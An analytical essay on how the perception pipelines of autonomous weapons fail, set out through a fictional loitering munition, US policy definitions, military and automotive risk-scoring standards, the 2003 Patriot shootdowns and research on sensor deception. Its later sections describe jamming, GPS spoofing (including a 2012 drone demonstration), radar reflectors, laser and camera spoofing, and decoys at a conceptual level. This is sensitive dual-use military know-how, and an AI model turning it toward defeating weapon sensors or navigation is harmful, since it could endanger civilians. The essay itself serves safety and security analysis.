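# Security and Safety Analysis of Perception in Autonomous Weapons

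## What an autonomous weapon perceives and how it decides

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It finds them through a perception pipeline, a chain of sensors and software that turns heat, light and radar echoes into a report of what is present and where. The weapon acts only on this report, so if the pipeline misidentifies an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, the weapon attacks the ambulance.

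Such a mistake can happen by accident, because of dust, a software bug, or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. An enemy can also cause it deliberately. Engineers have tended to handle these possibilities in separate disciplines. Safety analysis studies how a system could cause unintended harm, traditionally through faults, errors and unforeseen conditions. Security analysis studies how an intelligent opponent could make a system fail, and how to prevent it. A weapon's perception needs both kinds of analysis, and they may lead to different designs.

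### The definitions in US policy

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The US Department of Defense set out its own definition in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and revised it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service points out that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. It therefore covers a crude device that picks its own targets but not a sophisticated missile that flies to a target the operator chose.

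The 2023 edition has "an operator" where the 2012 edition had "a human operator". Dropping "human" probably didn't loosen the policy, since the newer glossary still defines an operator as a person. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Missiles that fly to a chosen target are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. A weapon sent against four chosen tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent against any tank of that model is autonomous, even if both carry the same camera and software. Semi-autonomous weapons may also acquire, track and identify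 targets by themselves, so many of the same perception failures can occur in them.

The 2023 wording defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition required force "resulting in damage", but the 2023 one omits those words. On a plain reading, a munition that dives at an ambulance and misses therefore produces an unintended engagement under the newer definition but not under the older one. Both definitions depend on what people intended, so if a commander orders a strike on a particular building, wrongly believing it to be a barracks, the strike arguably falls outside them, however bad the result.

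### Older weapons and newer ones

Horowitz said in an interview with Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*) that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles are approaching than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the algorithm, and the gun picks out the missiles and shoots at them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) cites the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. It finds targets by looking for radar emissions.

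These older weapons perceive very little. A seeker that responds to radar emissions detects the emission but nothing about the building underneath, which could be a school or a hospital, as Horowitz remarks of radar-guided missiles. But these weapons are predictable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that weapons built on machine learning are not, because their performance can drop quickly in surroundings unlike the training data and people struggle to audit the basis of their outputs. The same researchers want regulators to treat such weapons as a separate category. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, asks only for an update of the existing definitions. The technical difference matters here whatever the legal category, because nobody can write down in a sentence what triggers an image classifier, as the engineer who built a radar seeker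 could for that device.

Horowitz describes the newer kind to Schneider. Engineers train a classifier on, say, images of Russian tanks. The munition then flies to an area, checks one image after another, and attacks when the classifier finds a match. He sees early versions in Ukraine, where some drones can finish the last kilometre alone after jamming has cut the radio link. Enemy interference is one of the main reasons for giving a weapon this sort of autonomy, so the weapon will tend to operate where someone is already trying to corrupt its signals.

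Outsiders can't easily judge how well current projects cope. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects included surveillance and decision support as well as automatic target identification, so the figure is not a rate for targeting software alone.

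### A fictional weapon

This example follows the pipeline in a fictional loitering munition with a thermal camera, a radar and a satellite-navigation receiver. The munition is not modelled on any real product, and all the numbers below are invented. Its commander has authorised it to attack armoured vehicles inside a bounded area for a limited time. Lorries and ambulances also use the roads in that area.

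This is an autonomous weapon under the directive because the commander chose a class of vehicle and let the software select the individual vehicles. Suppose an ambulance is standing at the roadside with its engine running, and an armoured vehicle is parked nearby. Many designs follow the order of stages given here, but some software detects and classifies in a single step, and some combines the sensor data before it classifies anything.

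### One observation through the pipeline

The first stage is the *sensor reading*. The thermal camera outputs a grid of numbers, each measuring the heat arriving from one direction. The ambulance appears in that grid as a warm patch. Its colour is not recorded, and the red cross is quite possibly invisible too, since the paint may be almost the same temperature as the panel around it. The grid also doesn't record distance, so a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away. The radar does measure distance, but it captures little of the ambulance's shape.

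*Detection* separates the patches that might be objects from the background. The software passes on a box around the ambulance and discards the rest of the frame, including clues a person would have found useful, such as stretchers on the verge or a row of hospital tents. It also discards any object too faint to pass a cut-off, and later stages cannot recover it.

In *classification*, a trained model turns the contents of the box into scores, one for each class that the developers put on its list. Many models produce a raw score z for each class and convert it into a share p by the formula

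pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so that the shares add up to one. If the ambulance gets raw scores of 2 for armoured vehicle, 1 for lorry and 0 for ambulance, the shares come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raw scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given exactly the same shares, because the formula keeps only the differences between scores. The overall strength of the evidence disappears. A tractor, which is on nobody's list, also has to come out as some mixture of the three classes unless the developers have added a way to answer "none of these". And the output looks the same in every landscape. One scenario that Simmons-Edler and colleagues give is a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert; the scores it sends on there are ordinary numbers between zero and one, and nothing in them marks the change of scenery.

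*Tracking* links the detections in successive frames, so that the weapon has one vehicle with a path and a speed instead of thirty unconnected sightings. The software usually smooths the label over time as well. This is mostly a benefit, but it hides the doubt that flicker between "lorry" and "armoured vehicle" would have revealed. Tracks can also swap. If the ambulance pulls out and passes close to the armoured vehicle, the software may attach each vehicle's history to the other, and the ambulance is then labelled "armoured vehicle" on the strength of good evidence about the other vehicle.

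*Sensor fusion* combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate. Suppose the camera places the vehicle 100 metres along the road and the radar places it at 140 metres, each with a stated uncertainty of 10 metres. A standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, which here gives 120 metres with an uncertainty of about 7 metres. The stated uncertainty falls even though neither sensor detected anything at 120 metres, because the formula uses only each sensor's stated uncertainty and ignores the gap between the readings. Unless the designers add a separate check for disagreement, the next stage receives only the combined estimate and its lower uncertainty, with no sign that the sensors disagreed.

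The *position estimate* converts this into map coordinates. The software takes the weapon's own position from satellite navigation and adds the vehicle's direction and distance from the weapon. An error in direction causes a position error that grows with distance, reaching about 35 metres for one degree at two kilometres. An error in the weapon's own position shifts every object on the map by the same amount, so the vehicles' positions relative to one another stay the same. The coordinates do not indicate which kind of error they contain.

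The *engagement rule* is the last step. In the fictional weapon, it tests whether the share for "armoured vehicle" exceeds the decision threshold (the confidence above which the system treats an object as a target), whether the coordinates lie inside the boundary, and whether the authorised time is still running. It then issues a command to attack or not to attack. The ambulance, at 0.67, is a target if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.9. Even a bug-free rule that faithfully implements the commander's order can let the attack go ahead, because all three tests check only what was reported about the ambulance.

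### The four basic errors

A report can be wrong in four ways, and they have rather different consequences.

1. A missed target: an armoured vehicle is there and the report omits it. This is a military failure and may cost lives on the weapon's own side, but the weapon uses no force, so no unintended engagement follows.
2. A false target: the report contains an armoured vehicle where there is no vehicle of any kind, only a sun-warmed rock or an imitation.
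3. A wrong class: a real vehicle is there with the wrong label, like the ambulance above. The reverse mistake, an armoured vehicle with the label "lorry", has the same effect as a missed target.
4. A wrong location: the label is right and the coordinates are not. The weapon may then strike beside the vehicle, or it may attack an armoured vehicle outside the boundary, where the commander never authorised an attack and where friendly forces might be.

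Errors can combine, and reducing one may increase another. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 spared the ambulance in the example, but it would also spare every armoured vehicle that scores 0.8.

### Hazards and threats

A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions, leads to a loss such as a civilian death. In the example, the hazard is an armed weapon with a report that labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. Whether anyone dies depends on where the boundary lies, how the threshold is set, and whether a person has the time and means to call off the attack. The idea is useful because engineers can look for ways out of the hazard before a loss occurs, and because the hazard is the same whether dust or an enemy caused it.

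A threat is an opponent with the aim, access and means to cause a failure. One opponent wants the weapon to miss its vehicles, another wants the weapon to be wasted on a false target, and a third might want it to hit an ambulance because of the outrage that would follow. Access is easier to gain than in a computer break-in, because a weapon that searches a road takes in whatever is there. Anyone who can park something on that road can supply an input to the pipeline.

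### What the directive lists as causes

Since 2012, US policy has listed accidents and attacks together as causes of failure. The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's directive is to minimise failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", and the glossary of the 2012 edition lists their causes. These include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, problems between people and machines, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The same sentence also lists enemy cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (supplying a false signal that the receiver accepts) and decoys (objects made to pass for targets). An unintended engagement is only one possible result of such failures; a jammed weapon may do nothing instead.

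The 2023 edition keeps the whole list, with only small changes in wording, such as "faulty human-machine interaction" for "human-machine interaction failures". Elsewhere the Department of Defense adds a requirement that the AI in such weapons be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". But it still refers developers to one standard for system safety and another document for cybersecurity, and a decoy doesn't fit neatly under either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. A plywood decoy tank violates none of these, because nobody has read, altered or switched off anything. The memorandum's definition of "robustness", as keeping up performance under a variety of circumstances, comes closer, but it doesn't mention an opponent who chooses the circumstances.

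The same memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a period that ended by the end of September 2026, so the 2023 wording may not be the last. In that wording, the Department of Defense added a definition of minimising failure that affects every defence against deception. It requires reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the glossary gives no number for "acceptable". Because the weapon must still meet its mission objectives, the definition rules out preventing unintended engagements by never firing.

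## Accidental failures and deliberate attacks

The developer of the fictional munition might try to show that unintended engagements are acceptably rare by reporting that, in trials, the weapon mistook protected vehicles, such as ambulances, for armoured vehicles in 0.24 per cent of encounters. A commander might accept that rate, but the trials included no enemy, and the commander needs to know whether the rate will hold when someone is trying to deceive the weapon.

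### Why a measured error rate may not hold under attack

A short argument suggests that it may not:

1. A measured error rate is an average over the conditions in which the trials took place.
2. In an opposed environment, the opponent chooses some of the conditions.
3. The opponent can therefore make a rare and dangerous condition common, so the measured rate need not be an upper limit on the rate under attack.

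If condition c made up a share P(c) of the trials, and the weapon erred at a rate r(c) in that condition, the measured rate is

R = Σ P(c) × r(c)

Suppose 90 per cent of the trials took place on clear roads, where the weapon erred in 0.1 per cent of encounters, and 9.9 per cent took place in dust, where it erred in 1 per cent. In the remaining 0.1 per cent, something hid half of the vehicle, and the weapon erred half the time. The overall error rate was then about 0.24 per cent. An opponent who wants the weapon to hit ambulances and can hide half of each one raises the error rate to 50 per cent, about 200 times the rate that the trials correctly measured.

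The measured rate R limits the error rate r(c) in common conditions. No single term in the sum can exceed R, so r(c) can't exceed R / P(c). This limit is about 2.4 per cent for dust. For the half-hidden vehicle it is 239 per cent, which rules out no possible error rate, and for a condition that never occurred in the trials the formula gives no limit.

After a series of workshops on autonomous systems, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) reached a more general version of this conclusion. They wrote in *Assured Autonomy* that an argument that a system is safe is useful only in its intended context, which includes the faults and threats its makers assumed.

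The claim most open to criticism is probably that the opponent chooses the conditions. Opponents can't control the weather, may not know which conditions confuse the weapon, and may get only a few attempts. An opponent hiding tanks wants the weapon to overlook them, and may have no effect on whether it mistakes ambulances for targets. The error rate measured in trials may therefore still hold against some opponents. But a developer who relies on that rate has to show that the opponent can't create the conditions that cause errors, and ordinary trials provide no evidence of that.

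Safety engineers also build in margins for unusual disturbances rather than relying on averages alone. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of research on software-controlled machines, explains that these margins may fail because control engineers typically assume that sensor noise stays within known bounds or follows a known statistical pattern, and attackers have shaped false signals to fit the expected pattern.

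### Two sensors that confirm each other

Suppose the munition may attack only when its camera and its radar both confirm an armoured vehicle, and each of them wrongly confirms a protected vehicle once in 1,000 cases. If the errors are independent, both sensors err together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of cases. Now suppose an opponent can deceive both sensors in one encounter in 100. The joint error rate becomes

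0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

which is about 10,000 times the original figure.

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess that the opponent succeeds in one encounter in 100. Success in only one encounter in a million would already double the joint error rate. To defend the original figure, the developer has to show that joint deceptions are much rarer than that, which depends on the opponent as much as on the sensors. Reducing accidental errors wouldn't be enough. If each sensor erred by accident only once in 10,000 cases, accidental joint errors would fall to one in 100 million, but with deceptions included, the total would still be about one in 100.

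The vulnerable assumption is independence. In general,

P(both err) = P(camera errs) × P(radar errs, given that the camera has erred)

and independence sets the last factor at 1/1,000. An opponent who works on both sensors pushes it towards one. Accidents can push it up too. If some kinds of weather disturbed both sensors, so that the radar erred in half of the cases in which the camera did, the joint rate would be one in 2,000. That is 500 times the original figure with no enemy present. How hard it is to deceive a real camera and a real radar at the same moment depends on the sensors and on how the software compares them.

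### How safety engineers score risk

Engineers on US weapons programmes turn such figures into risk ratings using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). Each rating combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Severity has four categories, and any mishap that could kill someone belongs in the worst, "Catastrophic". The table gives the probability levels and the resulting risk for a catastrophic mishap.

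| Probability level | Example value | Risk if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | From 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |

The example values come from a non-binding appendix, and engineers who lack data use verbal descriptions instead. Another level, "Eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and engineers can never assign it on the basis of training and warnings alone.

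With these values, the presence of an opponent makes the two-sensor weapon's error rate 10,000 times as high. This moves its probability level from Remote to Probable but raises its risk rating by only one step, from Serious to High.

The rating also depends on the unit engineers use to measure the error rate. An error rate of one in a million is Remote when measured per encounter, but the same rate gives 0.05 expected errors over 50,000 encounters, which is Probable. The Department of Defense lets programmes measure by missile firings, flight hours or the life of one item, among other units, and requires them to document the numerical definitions they use.

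For software, engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with the software's degree of control. The standard doesn't rely on probability alone because past failures of other programs are no guide to a new one. The highest control category is for software that commands dangerous hardware when no person or safety mechanism can reliably intervene to prevent a mishap. If an error in such software could kill someone, the development programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. If it omits any of this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

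This method suits deliberate attacks fairly well because it does not require an estimate of how often an enemy will attack. Its code analysis is a weakness, however, because an image classifier's behaviour depends much more on its trained values than on its code.

The Department of Defense amended the standard in September 2023. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendment added a definition of civilian harm and listed mitigating such harm among the requirements that programmes may have to meet. The amendment came out of a Pentagon plan that called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a strike after launch. None of the changes Hales lists affects the probability levels.

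### How security engineers score risk

Carmakers have a comparable problem, because someone who takes over a car's brakes can kill people. Their standard for it is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which shows how security engineers score risk when lives are at stake, though it doesn't cover weapons. The score combines impact with attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack. The definition doesn't include the probability that anyone will try.

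Analysts rate impact in four categories: safety, finance, operation and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), they must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for accidental malfunctions. Safety and security engineers in the car industry therefore use the same scale for harm but combine it with different factors.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes how an analyst rates impact and feasibility on four levels each and converts the pair into a risk value from 1 to 5, for example with a matrix. Where several attack paths lead to the same result, the standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest. The calculation does not average over conditions, because the analyst assumes that the opponent will find the easiest path.

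In one of the standard's example methods, the analyst adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. In a hypothetical attack on the munition's classifier, the first team needs five months (17 points), expert skills (6), specialised equipment (4) and an easy opportunity (1), but no inside knowledge (0). The total is 28, so feasibility is very low. If the team then publishes its method, another team might need only a week (1) and moderate skills (3) to attack the same unmodified munition. With the other scores unchanged, the total falls to 9 and feasibility becomes high.

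Breier and Hou found similar swings when they rated four attack steps on vehicle electronics. The ratings of three steps changed with the attacker's prior knowledge and access, and one step received every rating from very low to high. The standard's two other example methods are more consistent but cruder, since they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the component is. It's also unclear how they would rate a decoy, because an opponent can put one beside a road without touching the weapon or its network.

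### Whether an attack has a probability

Terrorism analysts usually count the chance of an attempted attack as part of the risk. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the literature mostly defines risk by threat (the chance of an attempt), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Many methods multiply these three.

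Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods built on this formula can misdirect spending on protection. Waterproofing a camera doesn't change how often it rains, but defending against an attack may well change how often it occurs, because opponents can look at the defence before they choose what to do.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a decision. Opponents try to deceive the munition in 10 encounters out of 100, targeting the camera eight times and the satellite-navigation receiver twice. Half the attempts on each sensor succeed, making five successes. The developer can afford only one of two repairs. Repair A cuts the success rate against the camera to 5 per cent and leaves navigation as it was. Repair B cuts both success rates to 20 per cent. If the opponents carry on as before, A leaves 1.4 successes per 100 encounters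 and B leaves two, so A is better according to the formula. But after repair A the opponents can turn all ten attempts on navigation and succeed five times, as many as before the repair. After repair B they can succeed only twice, whichever sensor they target.

SecurityInfoWatch, in *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, quotes Cox's alternative, in which the defender predicts the opponent's best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence that does best against the response it would provoke. In the example, this leads to repair B.

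Ratings are still defensible in practice because a developer with a long list of known weaknesses has to start somewhere, and predicting an opponent's best response requires knowing what the opponent wants, can afford and has noticed. Opponents also can't always switch methods quickly. If they needed a year to learn navigation spoofing, repair A would be the better choice for that year. These reasons justify using ratings to sort a list, as long as someone redoes them after each repair, but they don't justify presenting the product of the ratings as the remaining risk.

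Even the sorting can go wrong if analysts make different assumptions about the attacker, as the swings in the car industry's ratings show. Breier and Hou propose a partial remedy for the hardware attacks they study. A component gets no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does, so missing evidence can't make it look safer.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose radar and software track and classify airborne objects. In March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. In April, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the resulting shootdown killed the pilot. The official inquiries didn't attribute either loss to enemy deception.

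According to the UK Ministry of Defence's (2004) accident summary on Tornado ZG710, the Patriot's software classified the descending British aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they had to fit many such missiles from around the world. The battery sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure on board. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited its contact with other units. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

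The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed the whole system in *Patriot System Performance*. It found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly and that exercises had already revealed the problem. It also found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

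Even good software can produce a large share of false missile reports when friendly sorties far outnumber missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that it mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct reports, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong. In a war with 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same software would probably raise no false alarms.

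Conditions can therefore differ from those the designers assumed even when no opponent has changed them. The Patriot case supports the claim that an error rate holds only for a particular set of conditions, and it is a reason not to assume that an enemy caused every failure. It is an imperfect test of an autonomous weapon because people decided to fire on the Tornado, but they acted on a false report from the software, with little time and little other information.

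### One repair for accidents and attacks

An enemy could have exploited some of the same weaknesses. A battery that relies on a coded answer has the same problem whether the answer is missing because a power supply has failed or because someone is jamming the signal. One could therefore object to distinguishing accidents from attacks. If both work through the same flaw, engineers might do better to repair it than to argue about who would trigger it.

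Bulusu's work supports this view. He classifies each disturbance by its origin, the part of the system where it appears, and its effect. A worn sensor and a spoofed one differ in origin, but both can put a false value into the sensor data. Across drones, cars, industrial plants and medical devices, Bulusu finds the same underlying weaknesses, including too much trust in sensors and too few records for investigators to work out what happened. With poor records, investigators may never learn whether wear or an enemy caused a false reading, and they can then be confident only in a repair that works in both cases.

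Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, also treats accidental and deliberate causes together. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected surroundings and malfunctions as ways in which many weapons could attack their own side. In his account, the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is in its surroundings and how long it runs before someone can correct it, whatever caused the failure. A limit on how long the munition may search, or a way to call it back, therefore reduces the harm from both dust and decoys.

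*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines an accident as any failure of an autonomous weapon that causes unintended harm to people. It uses the US directive's list of causes of failure, which includes attacks, so a failure caused by an attack can also count as an accident. UNIDIR also warns about tight coupling, where what happens in one part of a system directly affects the next, with no slack in between. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, for example. A delay might also defeat a deception that an opponent can keep up only briefly.

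The objection is right about flaws of this kind, which is a good reason to look for hazards and attacks together, as STPA-Sec does by extending a hazard analysis to deliberate attacks. But it doesn't hold for every repair. Adding a third independent sensor to the munition, also with one error in 1,000, would cut accidental joint errors to one in a billion, but it wouldn't stop an opponent who can deceive all three. Similarly, a filter that removes ordinary noise may let through a false signal deliberately shaped to look like noise.

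Accidental failures and deliberate attacks can also differ in timing. Scharre points out that weapons of the same type may share a failure mode, so that large numbers of them fail at once. If the cause is accidental, such as dust, weapons in different places will often encounter it at different times. But an opponent who has found the flaw can wait to exploit it until it would do the most damage.

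### What security analysis misses

Security analysis can also miss accidental failures, even when a team follows the method correctly. The car industry's standard defines an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions", and analysts rate the feasibility of attack paths. Fog on a lens involves no deliberate action, so it has no attack path and receives no rating.

Many failures in the field are accidental. Sensors drift as they age, and the error may build up too slowly for anyone to notice. Batteries run down and payloads change, which alters how a drone flies. Bulusu describes how a loss of calibration can make fusion software misread its sensors even when each sensor works properly. He counts this among the mismatches between the software's model and the physical machine, to which he attributes a large portion of real-world failures. Testing often misses these mismatches because they appear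 only when several conditions coincide. A classifier may also fail on unfamiliar terrain without an attack, as in the forest-and-desert case.

UNIDIR adds causes outside the machine, such as poor training, badly designed displays, and civilian objects that resemble targets. The situation may also change after launch. For example, an ambulance can drive into the search area five minutes after the commander has checked it, and the munition can detect the ambulance without anyone having intended this.

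Ordinary causes such as dust can produce more errors than deliberate attacks because they are more common. Suppose a munition meets dust in 20 encounters out of 100 and errs in 2 per cent of those, while opponents try to deceive it in one encounter out of 100 and succeed 30 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 encounters, dust causes 40 wrongful strikes and deception causes 30, so a perfect defence against deception would prevent fewer than half of them.

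## Deceiving the sensors

An opponent can cause any of the four basic errors by interfering with a weapon's sensors, before the software has classified anything. The opponent can use jamming, spoofing, decoys or camouflage, and these methods differ in what reaches the sensor. Camouflage covers or alters a real target, for example by putting a net over a tank or giving it the outline of a lorry.

| Method | What the sensor receives | Usual error |
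|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise or glare, with no usable reading | Missed target, or wrong location if the weapon flies on without a position fix |
| Spoofing | A false signal in the expected form | Wrong location (navigation), false or missed target (radar and laser) |
| Decoy | An accurate reading of an imitation | False target |
| Camouflage | An accurate reading of a covered or altered target | Missed target or wrong class |

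These methods don't usually make a weapon mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, because most opponents are trying to protect their own equipment. But if someone bolts a plywood turret onto a lorry with people inside, the lorry becomes a decoy and the weapon can misclassify it as an armoured vehicle. Camouflage can also endanger lorries indirectly, if developers respond to tanks disguised as lorries by letting the weapon accept weaker evidence that a vehicle is a tank.

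### An inflatable tank, a net and a replayed signal

The line between decoys and spoofing is sometimes unclear. Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę*, a Polish summary of a Telegraph investigation, describes an advertisement for the Chinese manufacturer Gauss in which a woman says that a customer ordered 500 inflatable tanks and then asked for heating pads and metallic paint. A heated inflatable tank is a decoy, even though its heat imitates an engine, because the thermal camera is measuring real heat from a real object. Testing whether a signal is authentic will therefore never expose the tank. If it also transmitted false radar echoes, it would be a decoy carrying a spoofer, and the defender would need a countermeasure for each.

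A net camouflages a vehicle without jamming the camera, which still gets a usable picture of the net. The same net with nothing under it is a decoy if its owner wants the enemy to suspect a vehicle there. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers already sell hangars and shelters that give off heat as if they held military equipment. A camera that sees only the cover may be unable to tell camouflage from a decoy.

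The hardest case is a replayed navigation signal, in which an opponent records genuine satellite signals in one place and rebroadcasts them in another. Every part of the message is authentic, yet the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that made the recording, and a slightly late time. This counts as spoofing because the receiver wrongly accepts the signal as having come straight from the satellites. Authenticating the message on its own proves who wrote it, but not when or by what route it arrived.

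### How each sensor can be deceived

Research on self-driving cars offers a way to sort these methods by the access they require. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates indirect attacks, which alter the surroundings, from direct attacks, which put a false signal into the sensor. Decoys and camouflage are indirect, so the opponent only needs access to the place the weapon will search. Jamming and spoofing are direct, so the opponent must get a signal to the sensor.

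*Satellite navigation* works by timing. Each satellite broadcasts the moment of transmission, and the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite as

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of transmission)

A satellite navigation receiver uses the travel time of each signal to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from at least four satellites, it can calculate its position and the exact time. A timing error of a millionth of a second in one signal changes the calculated distance by 300 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The format of the civilian signals is also public. In an Estonian summary by ERR of a report in *The Telegraph*, Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation explains that open signals are easy to decode and therefore easy to counterfeit. The opponent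 needs to be within radio range but doesn't need to see the weapon or know its type. Encryption makes military signals much harder to counterfeit, but opponents can still jam them.

*Radar* also measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. A stronger echo makes an object appear larger, so its apparent size can be very different from its physical size. The US Air Force exploited this with the Quail, a jet-powered drone that B-52 bombers carried during the Cold War. Its wingspan was only 1.5 metres, but reflectors made it look like a B-52 to Soviet radar operators, according to Lrytas' *Kodėl Rusija pradėjo bijoti Ukrainos dronų-masalų* (2025), a Lithuanian article that draws on Forbes. The Quail could make two turns and one change of speed to imitate a bomber's flight. It never flew in combat, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. An opponent who uses reflectors only has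 to put them in the radar's beam, and doesn't have to match transmitted false echoes to the radar's pulses.

*Laser ranging* measures distance with pulses of light and builds up a three-dimensional set of points. Curran and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used lasers to make false objects appear in car sensors' readings, and others in which real objects disappeared. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to keep the beam on the sensor, which is presumably harder with a fast-flying munition than with a car. Altering the surroundings avoids this problem. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of such research, describes an experiment in which detection models mistook 3D-printed polyhedrons for vehicles.

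*Visible-light cameras* only record incoming light, so they have no echo to check. In one experiment in the survey, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed-limit sign, and the classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. In another, electronic displays showed false pedestrians and vehicles that could make a car brake. Gupta and Passerone classify the displays as spoofing, but they are decoys by the definitions used here, since the camera records the screen correctly. Curran and colleagues cite experiments that used infrared light, sound and electromagnetic interference to put false signals directly into cameras.

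*Infrared cameras* that measure heat can be deceived by heaters, insulation and anything else that changes a surface's temperature. Researchers have also deceived infrared pedestrian detectors with designed patterns, but these patterns are adversarial examples, which exploit the trained model more than the camera.

Almost all of this research concerns civilian cars. Curran and colleagues complain that some studies count a single misclassification as success, others count getting past a popular defence, and few investigate whether the car then does anything dangerous. The same gap exists for weapons. A false object that appears for one frame would probably not pass the fictional munition's tracking stage, so an experiment that shows only a wrong label doesn't establish that an attack would follow. A decoy, however, can stay in view for as long as the munition's sensors are pointed at it.

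### The University of Texas tests

The best-known public demonstration of navigation spoofing took place in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how a University of Texas team spoofed an unmodified drone of a kind that police forces used. The drone was hovering at about 18 metres, using civilian GPS to hold its position, when the team broadcast false signals from a hilltop about 600 metres away. The drone's receiver accepted the signals and registered movement that wasn't happening, so the autopilot flew in the opposite direction to correct it.

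Although the drone took its height only from an altimeter, false GPS data could still affect its altitude. The fusion software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height before it used the altimeter reading, so a false report that the drone was rising made it descend. In the final three demonstrations, the team forced it sharply downwards, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

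Shepard and colleagues claimed only short-term control of the drone. They wrote that making a drone crash with a spoofer isn't difficult, but steering it precisely is, because the attacker must know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. The abstract of *Evaluation of Smart Grid and Civilian UAV Vulnerability to GPS Spoofing Attacks* reports that, at the same range, the researchers also took control of the clock in a receiver used for monitoring power grids.

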